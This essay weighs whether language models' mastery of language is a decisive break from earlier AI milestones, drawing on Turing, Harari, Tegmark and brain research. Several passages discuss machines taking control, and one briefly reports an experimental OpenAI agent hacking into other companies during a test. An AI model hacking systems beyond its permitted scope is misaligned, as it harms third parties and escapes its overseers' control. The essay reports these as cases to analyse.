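# Is AI's mastery of language a decisive shift? A comparison with earlier AI milestones

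## The claim and the milestones it is compared with

Since about 2022, artificial intelligence (AI) systems called language models have written and conversed in ordinary language well enough that many people cannot tell their text from a human's. Language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. The best-known product built on them is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In earlier AI milestones, a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat one of the strongest players of the board game Go in 2016. Researchers and commentators disagree about whether mastery of language is another milestone like these or a break with them.

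Mastery of language means reading and writing ordinary language about as well as educated people do, across most subjects. It does not by itself imply understanding or consciousness. The phrase was in use by March 2023, when the historian Yuval Noah Harari and co-writers warned that AI had acquired mastery of language and could now manipulate the "operating system of civilization" (Fortune, 2023).

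The disagreement matters most to people who forecast AI. The chess and Go victories came nineteen years apart, and each program could only play its own game. A forecaster who relies on that record will expect more isolated wins, years apart, each from a machine built for the purpose. If language was a threshold, the earlier record is a poor guide to what follows, and forecasts should rest on the few years since. Otherwise, the earlier record still counts, and ignoring it would discard most of the evidence.

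The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the best-known open problem in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, some forecasters had until recently expected the problem to stand until 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested only a month earlier that people and AI together might settle it by 2050. The proof came years ahead of these forecasts, but the timing alone doesn't show why. The turning point may have been language or something added to language models later, or AI may have been improving steadily at a rate that people underrated.

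### Making a language model

A language model works on tokens, short strings of characters that can be whole words or parts of words. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of "learning", which can be a single token but is more commonly split into "learn" and "-ing". *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) describes the usual way to build the list of tokens. The method starts with every individual character, then repeatedly adds the most frequent two-token sequence in the text as a new token until the list reaches a chosen size. Because the individual characters stay on the list, the model can accept any text, including words nobody has written before.

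Training consists of predicting the next token. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* has a convenient example in the unfinished sentence "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…". For every token on its list the network computes a probability of coming next. "Deserved" and "expected" should get high values, and "grapes" almost none. Suppose the model gives "deserved" a probability of 0.20 (an invented figure) and the original text does continue with "deserved". The error, which researchers call the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

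loss = −ln(0.20) ≈ 1.61

An algorithm called back-propagation then computes how a small change in each of the network's adjustable numbers, its weights, would alter the loss. A training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the model later gives "deserved" a probability of 0.25 in the same sentence, the loss has fallen to 1.39. Nobody needs to label the text, because the right answer is always the token that comes next in it. To write, the trained model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

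The first and longest stage of this is pretraining on a very large body of text. Meta's Llama 3 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Serrano and colleagues explain why this produces more than fluent prose, using a sentence about the year in which the Second Continental Congress signed the Declaration of Independence. "1501" would complete it just as grammatically as "1776", so past a certain point a model can lower its loss only by learning facts. Manning (2022), in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, argues more generally that sentence structure, the connotations of words and facts about the world all help with prediction, and that a model trained on prediction for long enough learns some of each.

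Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for machine translation. Its central mechanism is attention, in which the network scores how relevant the other tokens are to each token and mixes in information from them according to the scores. In *Large Language Models*, Türkoğlu (2026) gives the example of "river" a few words earlier showing which kind of "bank" is meant. A transformer also processes all parts of a long text at once instead of word by word. This suits graphics chips, which do many calculations in parallel, and made much larger models practical, such as GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020 and which has 175 billion weights. Serrano and colleagues add that nobody can measure how much the design contributes apart from permitting this growth, because training an older design at the same size would take far too long.

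A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow requests, so developers fine-tune it. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that much of fine-tuning is the same next-token training on a smaller and better set of examples. Developers then commonly add reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. People rank several answers to the same request, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward. In the OpenAI study that Türkoğlu reviews, people preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. For the largest models in that study, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

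Reinforcement learning can also reward correct answers instead of preferred ones. Developers use this method to make reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers and proper format, without first giving it worked solutions from people. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. A gain this large is hard to describe as minor refinement. But the training began from a pretrained language model, so the figures are not evidence of what the same method would do without one.

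### Three levels of mastery

People who say that AI has mastered language may have any of three achievements in mind, and the dates differ.

The lowest is fluent text. Language models are decades old, but for most of that time they were components of translation or speech recognition systems, where they helped choose the more natural wording. According to Serrano and colleagues, they have produced highly fluent text on their own only since around 2020. Earlier output was much like the word suggestions on an older phone, where each next word is plausible but the sentence soon stops making sense.

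In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. Of the baselines, they chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time and GPT-4o, a capable model from 2024, 21 per cent of the time.

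GPT-4o could write programs and summarise reports, and ELIZA could do neither, yet they scored almost the same at passing for a person. Passing for a person is therefore a bad measure of the most demanding achievement, which is doing work that somebody specifies in words. Before large language models, a team that wanted a translation system had to collect paired sentences and train it on them. With a language model, the user types "Translate this sentence into French" and adds the sentence. In spring 2022, Manning saw this as the first demonstration of an old goal of the field, a single learned model that does many different tasks when told on the spot what to do.

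GPT-3 already did some of this in 2020, well before any system passed Jones and Bergen's test, so AI did not reach the levels in order of difficulty. GPT-3's performance was uneven. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered 64.3 per cent of questions correctly with no examples in the prompt and 71.2 per cent with a few, but it did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Türkoğlu notes that GPT-3's developers left open whether the examples taught the model a new task or helped it recognise one from its training.

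Tasks specified in words have no upper limit of difficulty, which causes confusion. They include both translating a line about wine and proving a theorem. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) rank the evidence by difficulty. Their tiers, as Johnson describes them for the University of California, are adequate conversation, expert performance (such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields) and revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models have reached the first two. Anyone who argues that language was the decisive step has to say how far up this scale language alone took the models and how much later training added.

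### Breadth, pace and consequence

"Decisive" is also vague, and three tests make it more exact. An advance has breadth if it lets a system do many tasks it was not built for. It has pace if capability jumps above its earlier trend, or grows faster afterwards. Such a jump is called a discontinuity, and its size can be stated in years. In a ten-year discontinuity, one system achieves at once what the earlier trend would have taken ten years to reach. An advance has consequence if people and institutions outside the laboratory change what they do.

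GPT-3 meets the test of breadth but, at least in its first two years, not the test of consequence. Its developers trained it to predict text, and it could then translate, answer questions and summarise on request. Yet Serrano and colleagues describe language models as being of mostly academic interest until ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022 and gained over 100 million users within a few months. The model behind ChatGPT was better than the original GPT-3 and had gone through the kind of fine-tuning described above. It was also available on a web page where anybody could type a question. Consequence thus depends on a system's price and presentation as well as on what it can do, so a late public reaction is weak evidence of a late technical advance.

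In forecasting, pace affects how far to trust an old trend line, and breadth affects whether success at one task helps predict performance on the next. A milestone can be historic by one of these tests and ordinary by another, and much of the argument about language comes from people applying different tests.

### The milestones

A milestone is a publicly recognised first in AI. The table lists the milestones most often compared with language and the input each system accepted.

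| Date | System | What it accepted | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Deep Blue (IBM) | Chess positions | Beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match |
| February 2011 | Watson (IBM) | Quiz clues in English | Beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* |
| Autumn 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | Photographs | Won the ImageNet contest in recognising objects by a wide margin |
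| March 2016 | AlphaGo (DeepMind) | Go positions | Beat Lee Sedol, a leading professional, by four games to one |
| December 2017 | AlphaZero (DeepMind) | Positions in chess, Go or shogi | Reached superhuman play in all three games from the rules alone |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Any text | Did many language tasks from instructions or a few examples |
| November 2020 | AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind) | Sequences of amino acids | Predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory methods |
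| November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Conversation | Brought language models to the general public |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Text and images | Passed many examinations written for people |
| September 2024 | o1 (OpenAI), the first widely known reasoning model | Text, above all problems to solve | Raised scores sharply in mathematics and programming |
| November 2026 | Claude (Anthropic), with Levent Alpöge | A mathematician's directions | Proved the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions |

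Alpöge and Claude produced the proofs in the last row together. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community certified it as correct a day after its release, according to a statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

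Watson, in the second row, handled puns and allusions in English eleven years before ChatGPT, although only in quiz clues. The milestones therefore don't divide neatly into games before 2020 and language after it.

A list of public firsts is also biased because it leaves out work that had no audience. The table includes neither the transformer of 2017 nor the turn to large-scale pretraining in 2018, though Manning writes that "everything changed" that year. Google Translate improved markedly when it switched to neural networks in 2016 and again when it switched to transformers in 2020, but most users probably noticed only slightly better translations. The milestones alone make progress look like a series of sudden jumps. Some of the jumps may be real, and others may appear only because the list omits what happened in between, so tests of pace need measurements rather than a list of events.

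### Four rival answers

The threshold view is that language differs in kind from chess or Go because people record so much of their knowledge and do so much of their work in it. A few months after ChatGPT's release, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski wrote, "A threshold was reached," a line quoted in The Yale Review. The increment view is that language models are one more product of growing data, computation and technique, and will change society gradually, as printing and the internet did. A third view is that the field has taken the wrong approach. The neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued in a 2022 essay that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence, however long it is trained. The remaining view is that the decisive step came later, when reinforcement learning enabled fluent models to work through hard problems,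 or that it is still to come.

These answers are less exclusive than they sound. In a 2022 essay, Manning gave an early version of the threshold case but expected such models to still lack "a human-level ability for careful logical or causal reasoning". About two and a half years later, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model. Its release can support the threshold case, because its new ability grew out of a language model, or the case for the later step, because pretraining on text had not been enough to produce that ability.

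## The arguments for a threshold, and the replies

People who hold the threshold view give several separate arguments. These concern what language requires of a speaker, what Turing expected to follow once machines could converse, what institutions consist of, and what kind of problem language is. Any of them could be wrong without weakening the others, and none depends on language models being conscious.

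### Language as proof of general intelligence

For decades many AI researchers treated conversation as close to the field's final goal. Lenci (2023), in *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis*, calls it the Holy Grail of AI, because people regard language as the essence of human intelligence. A standard example shows why conversation looked so hard. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader has to know something about objects and containers to tell which is meant. Researchers call such pairs Winograd schemas. Understanding ordinary text takes similar knowledge of law, cooking, manners and everything else people write about.

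In the 1980s the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" for problems of this sort. She modelled it on "NP-complete", which describes a family of computing problems in which a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all. The usual reference for the coinage is Mallery's *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (1994), a paper first presented in 1988. In 1993 the entry *AI-complete* in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, gave vision and natural language as examples and reported that all attempts so far had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" they seemed to need. The 2003 version of *AI-complete* repeated that sentence with only the year changed.

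The argument for a threshold runs as follows.

1. A system can understand arbitrary language only if it has broad knowledge and can reason with it.
2. A system that can do this has general intelligence.
3. Language models understand arbitrary language about as well as educated people.
4. Therefore language models have general intelligence.

Anyone who used to call language AI-complete now faces a dilemma. Either general intelligence has arrived, or language was not AI-complete after all.

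Chen, Belkin and colleagues accept that AI has reached general intelligence. They require breadth across domains and real competence within them, but no more than people can show. They argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task or a human way of thinking. Johnson reports that they answer critics who say intelligence requires a body by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They answer critics who point to models' false statements by saying that people have false memories too.

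Several philosophers objected to Chen and colleagues' argument in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story noticed that they dismiss the demand for bodily skills as biased towards humans, although they themselves define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Will Conner found their treatment of agency too quick. General intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations, and their only answer is that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it never spoke unless asked.

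Tim Maudlin objects that a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Good answers are therefore not the same thing as intelligence, but they may still be evidence of it, because such a table would be too large to build. Suppose, for illustration, that an interrogator types 500 characters, each from a set of 30 symbols. The table then needs replies to 30^500 different inputs, or about 10^738, and the visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A model with 175 billion weights cannot store its conversations in this way and has to work out most of its replies. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant and says that language models prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller, but this assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the matter in dispute. The stronger part of his objection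 is that people should consider how an answer was produced, just as an examiner would want to know whether a student had a phone.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has a similar difficulty with an older thought experiment. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a rule book, and concluded that following rules is not understanding. Brooks replied in 2002 that the example was misleading, because a person working through so many rules would be billions of times too slow for anyone to think the system understood Chinese. ChatGPT follows its rules at the speed of conversation, so by that reasoning it understands Chinese. But in *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink*, Brooks says it doesn't, because it has no contact with the physical world. He admits that his two positions are inconsistent. *Meaning and understanding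 in large language models* (2023) argues instead that the models meet the conditions for real understanding.

Other researchers avoid the dilemma by giving up the idea that language is AI-complete. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, describes how language technology and the science of language grew apart, so that today's models are only distantly related to theories of how people process language. If engineers reached fluent conversation by such a different route, machines may have language without the abilities that accompany it in people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites the AI researcher François Chollet's related argument that test scores measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly interprets the models' success as competence on the particular range of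 tasks that people have given them. This last argument is weaker than it seems, because human competence also comes from a particular range of tasks, and people still count as generally intelligent.

The original idea has a weakness under a formal definition of AI-completeness, because mastering conversation doesn't guarantee the ability to solve every other AI problem. *AI-Complete*, by Alex_Altair and Costanza R, summarises the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's definition, under which a problem is AI-complete if people can solve it and every other AI problem can be efficiently converted into it. Any task is easy to convert into text if the text may contain anything, such as a million camera readings written out as digits, but mastery of ordinary language doesn't include reading those. If only ordinary sentences are allowed, catching a ball can't be converted.

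The order of events also counts against AI-completeness. If solving language solved everything, the other abilities should have arrived along with fluency. The pretrained model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero was already fluent, yet it needed reinforcement learning to become good at competition mathematics. A defender can reply that the model had already gained the ability in pretraining and that the later training only made it usable. Even so, the model's fluency didn't show that it could use that ability. A more modest claim still holds: language takes far more general knowledge than chess does, so a machine that masters it will be useful for many other things.

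### Conversation as a warning sign

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with the question "Can machines think?" and replaces it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to say which is which, while the man tries to cause a wrong answer. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Brooks reads the game as a rhetorical device for arguing that an interrogator who cannot tell the difference has no grounds for denying that the machine is intelligent.

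Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. In 2025, Jones and Bergen's participants identified GPT-4.5 correctly 27 per cent of the time, so the prediction came true about a quarter of a century late. Fulfilling it also took much more memory than the 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, that Turing had assumed. By Brooks's figures, the weights of ChatGPT's first model fill 700 gigabytes, 5,600 times as much.

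Turing expected a long wait for thinking machines and then rapid change. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in about 1951, he said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. According to Oxford University Press (2018), he called the prospect of machines superseding humans "remote" in 1951, and in 1952 he said it would be at least 100 years before a computer passed the test.

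The physicist Max Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns about the risks of AI. In Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he says that machines have arguably passed the Turing test, and that only six years earlier most experts had thought mastery of language and knowledge was decades away. The same year, he compared the passing of the test with Enrico Fermi's nuclear reactor of December 1942, the first to sustain a chain reaction. Physicists who heard about the reactor understood that the biggest obstacle to an atomic bomb had gone, and the first bomb exploded two years and seven months later.

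1. When researchers overcome the main obstacle to a dangerous technology, the technology follows within a few years.
2. Human-level conversation was the main obstacle to machines that people cannot control.
3. Machines now converse at that level.
4. Therefore machines that people cannot control are probably a few years away.

The reactor was a good warning because physicists had a theory of what it showed. A chain reaction depends on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. After n generations, one fission has led to an average of k^n fissions. Over a thousand generations, 10,000 fissions shrink to less than one if k is 0.99, while a single fission grows to about 21,000 if k is 1.01. A very small change around 1 therefore decides whether the reaction dies out or grows, and Fermi's reactor had just passed 1. Physicists also knew that a bomb needed nearly pure fissile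 material, brought together fast enough, and that reactors could make one such material, plutonium. In 1944, measurements of reactor-made plutonium ruled out the simplest design for a plutonium bomb, but physicists could use the theory to work out what had gone wrong and what to try instead.

Tegmark's comparison holds only if researchers know which steps remain between conversation and machines beyond control, and have reason to think those steps are short. The Turing test doesn't identify those steps or show that they are short, and no one has found a quantity like k for AI. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says in Johnson's article that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Tegmark's own estimates are correspondingly imprecise. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he says that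 AI has become very good at reading and writing but remains well below human level at some other tasks, and that experts expect the gap to close in two, five or ten years. Two years would be close to the interval after Fermi's reactor, but ten years would be much longer.

A further reason for doubt is that ELIZA and GPT-4o scored similarly, so a pass or a fail is poor evidence of the abilities that would make a machine dangerous. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) adds that Turing had in mind a different kind of machine, modelled on the low-energy human cortex and raised like a child. His expectations about what such machines would go on to do may not apply to a network trained on trillions of words.

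Sceptics and alarmists disagree even about which events are warnings. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, a noted sceptic of AI risk, once listed several "canaries in the coal mine", which included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited language tests such as Winograd schemas, according to notes in *New article from Oren Etzioni*. He left out the full Turing test because a warning would come too late by the time a machine passed it. Machines have now passed it, and people still disagree about whether it was a warning. After an experimental OpenAI agent hacked into other companies during a test, Tegmark told Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* in July 2026 that this was the canary, because such systems pursue goals out in the world.

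By late 2026 there was a better case that the remaining steps are short. Days after Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang wrote that superintelligence was arriving. His reason, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, was that coming models could automate AI research and so improve themselves. This is at least a specific step, and outsiders can measure progress towards it. But the evidence for it comes from models' research work, which the Turing test doesn't measure.

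### Institutions made of words

Yuval Noah Harari's argument is about power and does not depend on whether machines understand anything. He made it in a March 2023 article with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology (Mollman, 2023, *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’*). In the extract in *AI Devouring Human Culture* (Berkowitz, 2023), the three writers noted that no human can hope to beat a computer at chess any more, and asked what would happen when the same became true of art, politics and religion. They added that by 2028 humans might no longer run the US presidential race.

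The reasoning behind this is clearest in Harari's essay *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, from the following month. Harari argues that people created human rights, which are not written in anybody's DNA, by telling stories and writing laws. Money likewise gets its value from the stories that bankers and finance ministers tell. Banknotes are coloured paper, and more than 90 per cent of money exists only as computer records. In a talk at Davos in January 2026, published as the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), Harari drew the boldest form of the conclusion, that AI will take over anything made of words. The main example was Judaism, which gives people authority for their learning in books. Harari said that no one can remember every word of every Jewish book, but an AI easily can.

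1. Law, money and religion consist of words that people believe.
2. AI produces words better than most people do, or soon will.
3. Whoever produces words best gains authority over the institutions that consist of them.
4. Therefore AI will gain authority over law, money and religion.

The weak point is the step from producing words to holding authority. An excellent draft of a statute is not law until a legislature passes it. In Harari's own example, bankers and finance ministers can affect the value of money because of the offices they hold, which an equally eloquent stranger could not do. Harari also mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, Elizabeth Holmes and Bernie Madoff as people who created little value but told stories very well. They raised enormous sums with words, but courts convicted all of them, and the courts' power to do so did not depend on telling better stories. Harari could answer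 that courts also depend on a shared story. That is true, but the story is old and widely accepted, and a newcomer can't acquire its standing just by speaking well.

Critics made a related point soon after the essay appeared. On Econlib, the economist Pierre Lemieux described a race between machines learning to persuade and people learning not to be fooled. He thought state control of AI was more dangerous than leaving it free. A reader objected that the scarce resource is attention rather than text, since millions of people already produce political content for free. Another reader recalled becoming more supportive of the invasion of Iraq when Tony Blair argued for it. The first reader replied that Blair was famous and powerful, whereas an invented speaker would struggle to get anyone to listen.

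The second reader pointed to fraud, which is a good answer. Some swindlers text a stranger, pretend to have the wrong number, and chat for weeks or months before they mention money. This now takes a lot of human labour, but a chatbot could do it cheaply and remember everything the victim had said. These arguments come from blog comments, not data, but they identify a more plausible route to influence than a flood of text. A machine can win the trust of one person at a time, without any office or reputation, and trials of persuasion can test how well it does this.

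At Davos, Harari made a different argument, based on delegation. The moderator, a neuroscientist, pointed out that people still admire Usain Bolt although machines move faster, and expected readers to keep valuing human authors. Harari replied that many clients would follow an AI financial adviser with no life story over a human adviser who had one, if the AI gave better advice. He also told the story of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight for them and then lost the country to them.

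The objection about scarce attention doesn't apply to delegation, which needs no deception. But the AI adviser gains its influence by being right about investments, which takes knowledge and judgement as well as fluency, and the client still decides. Harari ended by asking the leaders present whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, and urged them to choose while they could. That plea makes sense only if the authority is still theirs to give. So the talk is more convincing as advice about a decision than as a deduction from the nature of language. It does point to a real contrast with earlier milestones, because nobody could have asked Deep Blue to draft a contract or manage a pension.

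### A problem nobody can specify

The writer William Benzon contrasts chess and language as two kinds of problem. Chess has 64 squares, six kinds of piece, a rule for every move and an exact definition of winning. White has 20 possible first moves, sixteen with pawns and four with knights. (Benzon's essay gives 24, but the error doesn't affect his argument.) Black has 20 replies, which makes 400 possible openings after one move each. After two moves each there are 197,281. The number of possible sequences soon becomes too large for a computer to list, but a program can always work out the legal moves and recognise a win.

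Unlike a board game, English has no complete set of written rules, and no arrangement of sentences counts as winning a conversation. What can sensibly be said next may depend on any fact about the world.

1. Chess programs succeeded on a problem whose rules and goal people could specify completely.
2. People cannot specify language in this way, or most of the work that they do.
3. A method that masters language therefore works on at least one problem of the kind that most human work presents.
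4. So success at language is a better sign of what else machines will be able to do than success at chess was.

The history of linguistics partly supports this. Noam Chomsky argued that children can learn a language only because they are born with a universal grammar. Brooks remembers angry arguments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 2000s, when Chomsky's followers said that statistical methods would never produce anything useful about language. Language models then learned to write grammatically with no grammar built in. They needed far more words than any child hears, so Chomsky may still be right about children. But the models showed that engineers can give a machine a skill without first writing down its rules.

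The computer scientist Peter Denning, whose book *Turing's Mistake* is the subject of RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ никогда не станет человеком*, objects that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot put it into words. A great violinist cannot tell a pupil what playing feels like. Denning also cites Cyc, a project that spent 40 years writing down common-sense facts and collected 25 million of them without producing an intelligent system. But Cyc relied on stating knowledge explicitly, and language models do not. Grammar is largely tacit too, since most English speakers cannot state the rule that makes "a big red box" sound better than "a red big box", yet the models follow it. The violinist's skill is harder for them because text contains plenty of examples of grammar but none of bowing, not because the skill is tacit.

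The first of two good replies to Benzon is that language was not the earliest success of this kind. Nobody can specify what makes a photograph a picture of a cat either, and AlexNet learned to recognise objects in photographs in 2012. On this view, the important change was from problems that programmers specify to problems that networks learn to solve from examples, and it came ten years before ChatGPT. Language then extended that change to many more tasks.

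The second reply is that developers did specify a goal for language. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token, and the loss scores every prediction exactly, much as the rules of chess give every game an exact result. Good conversation has no such score, but pretraining does not need one. The training of reasoning models was closer still to chess, because developers rewarded answers that a program could check. In the Riemann proof, which the Lean community certified the day after its release, Lean serves the same purpose as the rules of chess by accepting only valid steps. Benzon's contrast therefore explains the breadth of language models well, but it is less helpful in explaining their most spectacular results, which came on problems where a computer can check the answer.

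### When a feat stops counting

People once thought chess required general intelligence, and later thought the same of language, which they called AI-complete. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent and might sometimes be bored with chess. Deep Blue won by calculation and could do nothing but play chess, and people concluded that chess had not needed general intelligence. Once a machine can do something, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence. This has happened so often that researchers have a name for it, the AI effect.

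Something similar has partly happened to the Turing test. Brooks wrote at the end of 2023 that it had "evaporated", because people had largely stopped discussing it just when machines were getting good at it. CounterPunch's *The New Religion of AI Accelerationism* (2026) notes that a published pass drew little public attention. ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까* reports that Chen and colleagues think this level of ability would have counted as human-level AI ten years earlier. They complain that critics concede each success and then predict failure at the next step, refusing to be convinced without offering a theory.

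Some critics deserve the complaint more than others. It's reasonable to revise a standard after learning that a machine can meet it by unexpected means, as people did with chess, but less reasonable to do so every time. A fair check is whether the critic named the standard in advance. Searle's 1980 argument already assumed a machine with perfect Chinese, so those who accept it haven't changed their standard. Brooks has changed his, and says so. Believers in a threshold also change theirs, as Tegmark did when he moved the warning from conversation to agents.

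Language has also led to larger claims than chess did. Few people took Deep Blue's victory to mean that general intelligence had arrived. Chen and colleagues now say that it has, and so does Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to CounterPunch. Many researchers remain unconvinced. In a March 2025 survey that ZDNet Korea cites, 76 per cent thought that making current systems bigger was unlikely to reach human-level AI. But a researcher could hold that view about future progress and still grant that language was a larger step than chess. IBM lost little by retiring Deep Blue after the match because no later system depended on it, whereas the systems that went on to prove theorems and write software are still language models.

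## What human minds show about language and thought

Humans are the only other users of language as capable as today's models, so people on every side of the argument cite them as evidence. If humans think in words, a machine that has mastered words has probably also learned to do a good deal of thinking. But if humans think by other means and use words mainly to report the results, a fluent machine might have learned only how to produce such reports.

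### Thinking without words

If some kind of thinking requires language, the brain areas that process language should be active whenever people think that way, and people who lose their language should also lose the ability to think that way. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review two decades of evidence on both predictions in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* and conclude that no kind of thinking tested so far requires language.

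The imaging studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Researchers first find each volunteer's language areas by having the volunteer read or hear sentences, and then something that looks or sounds similar but has no meaning, such as a list of invented words ("blunker", "stowlaf"). The areas that respond more strongly to the sentences make up the language network, which lies mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. This network responds to speech, writing and sign language, and it is active both when people produce language and when they understand it. It responds most strongly to sentences, less to lists of real words and least to invented words, so it evidently handles both grammar and word meanings. If people thought in language, this network should be active when they think.

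The researchers then measure activity in the same areas during tasks that require thought but not language, such as adding numbers, solving a logic problem or working out what another person believes. The language network is largely inactive during these tasks. Arithmetic, logic, unfamiliar problems and reading computer code engage a separate set of areas, the multiple demand network. Reasoning about other people's beliefs engages another, the theory of mind network.

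People with aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, are better evidence than scans of whether thought needs language, because an area that is active in a scan may not be necessary. In one study that Fedorenko and colleagues cite, the language network responded to pictures of events, though less than to sentences about the same events. Yet people with aphasia did as well as healthy people on a task about events that used no words. Researchers check that such patients have lost grammar and vocabulary, and not merely the ability to speak or hear, and then test what they can still do. Some people with severe aphasia can do arithmetic and algebra, reason about causes, find their way around and work out what somebody else believes. In the Nautilus interview *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?*, Fedorenko adds that some can solve sudoku puzzles.

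These patients alone don't settle whether language and reasoning depend on separate mechanisms. A single mechanism might serve both, with damage destroying language first because language demands more of it. Researchers therefore also look for people with the opposite pattern, whose language is intact but whose reasoning is not. They call the two patterns together a double dissociation. Fedorenko and colleagues find the opposite pattern in Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder that causes intellectual disability but largely spares grammar and word meanings, and in patients who speak normally after brain damage but reason poorly. This pattern matters more for AI than the first, because it means that even in people, a full command of language doesn't guarantee good reasoning.

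Language still has a large role under this conclusion. Fedorenko and colleagues think civilisation would have been impossible without it, because it lets each generation pass on what it knows. They accept that words and other symbols can make some tasks easier, and that somebody may yet find a kind of thinking that needs language. Many people have an inner voice, but Fedorenko says in Nautilus that complex thought cannot depend on it, because a fair number of people report having none. She adds that its role in those who do have one is still being studied.

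### The step from brains to machines

Researchers used this evidence to explain ChatGPT's mistakes soon after its release. The Atlantic's *The Difference Between Speaking and Thinking* (2023) describes the chatbot miscounting the letters in "nineteen" and warning that the shell of a frying egg might crack if the cook flips it too hard. Anna Ivanova, Kyle Mahowald and their co-authors distinguished formal competence (producing fluent, grammatical sentences) from functional competence (using language to reason or to deal with the world). ChatGPT at the time was good at the first and poor at the second, but later models stopped making most mistakes of this kind.

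In a November 2025 essay for The Verge, Benjamin Riley, founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance, used the same evidence to predict that no number of data centres will produce thinking. Landymore's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says* reports his view that language models only "emulate the communicative function of language" and that thinking is a separate process.

Riley's premise about brains is well supported, but the conclusion about machines does not follow, because text contains more than what the language network contributes to it. A mathematician may work out a proof without much help from the language network and then write it down. The written proof contains the reasoning, and a reader can recover it because each line follows from earlier ones. A model that learns to predict such lines accurately needs some way of determining what follows from the earlier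 lines.

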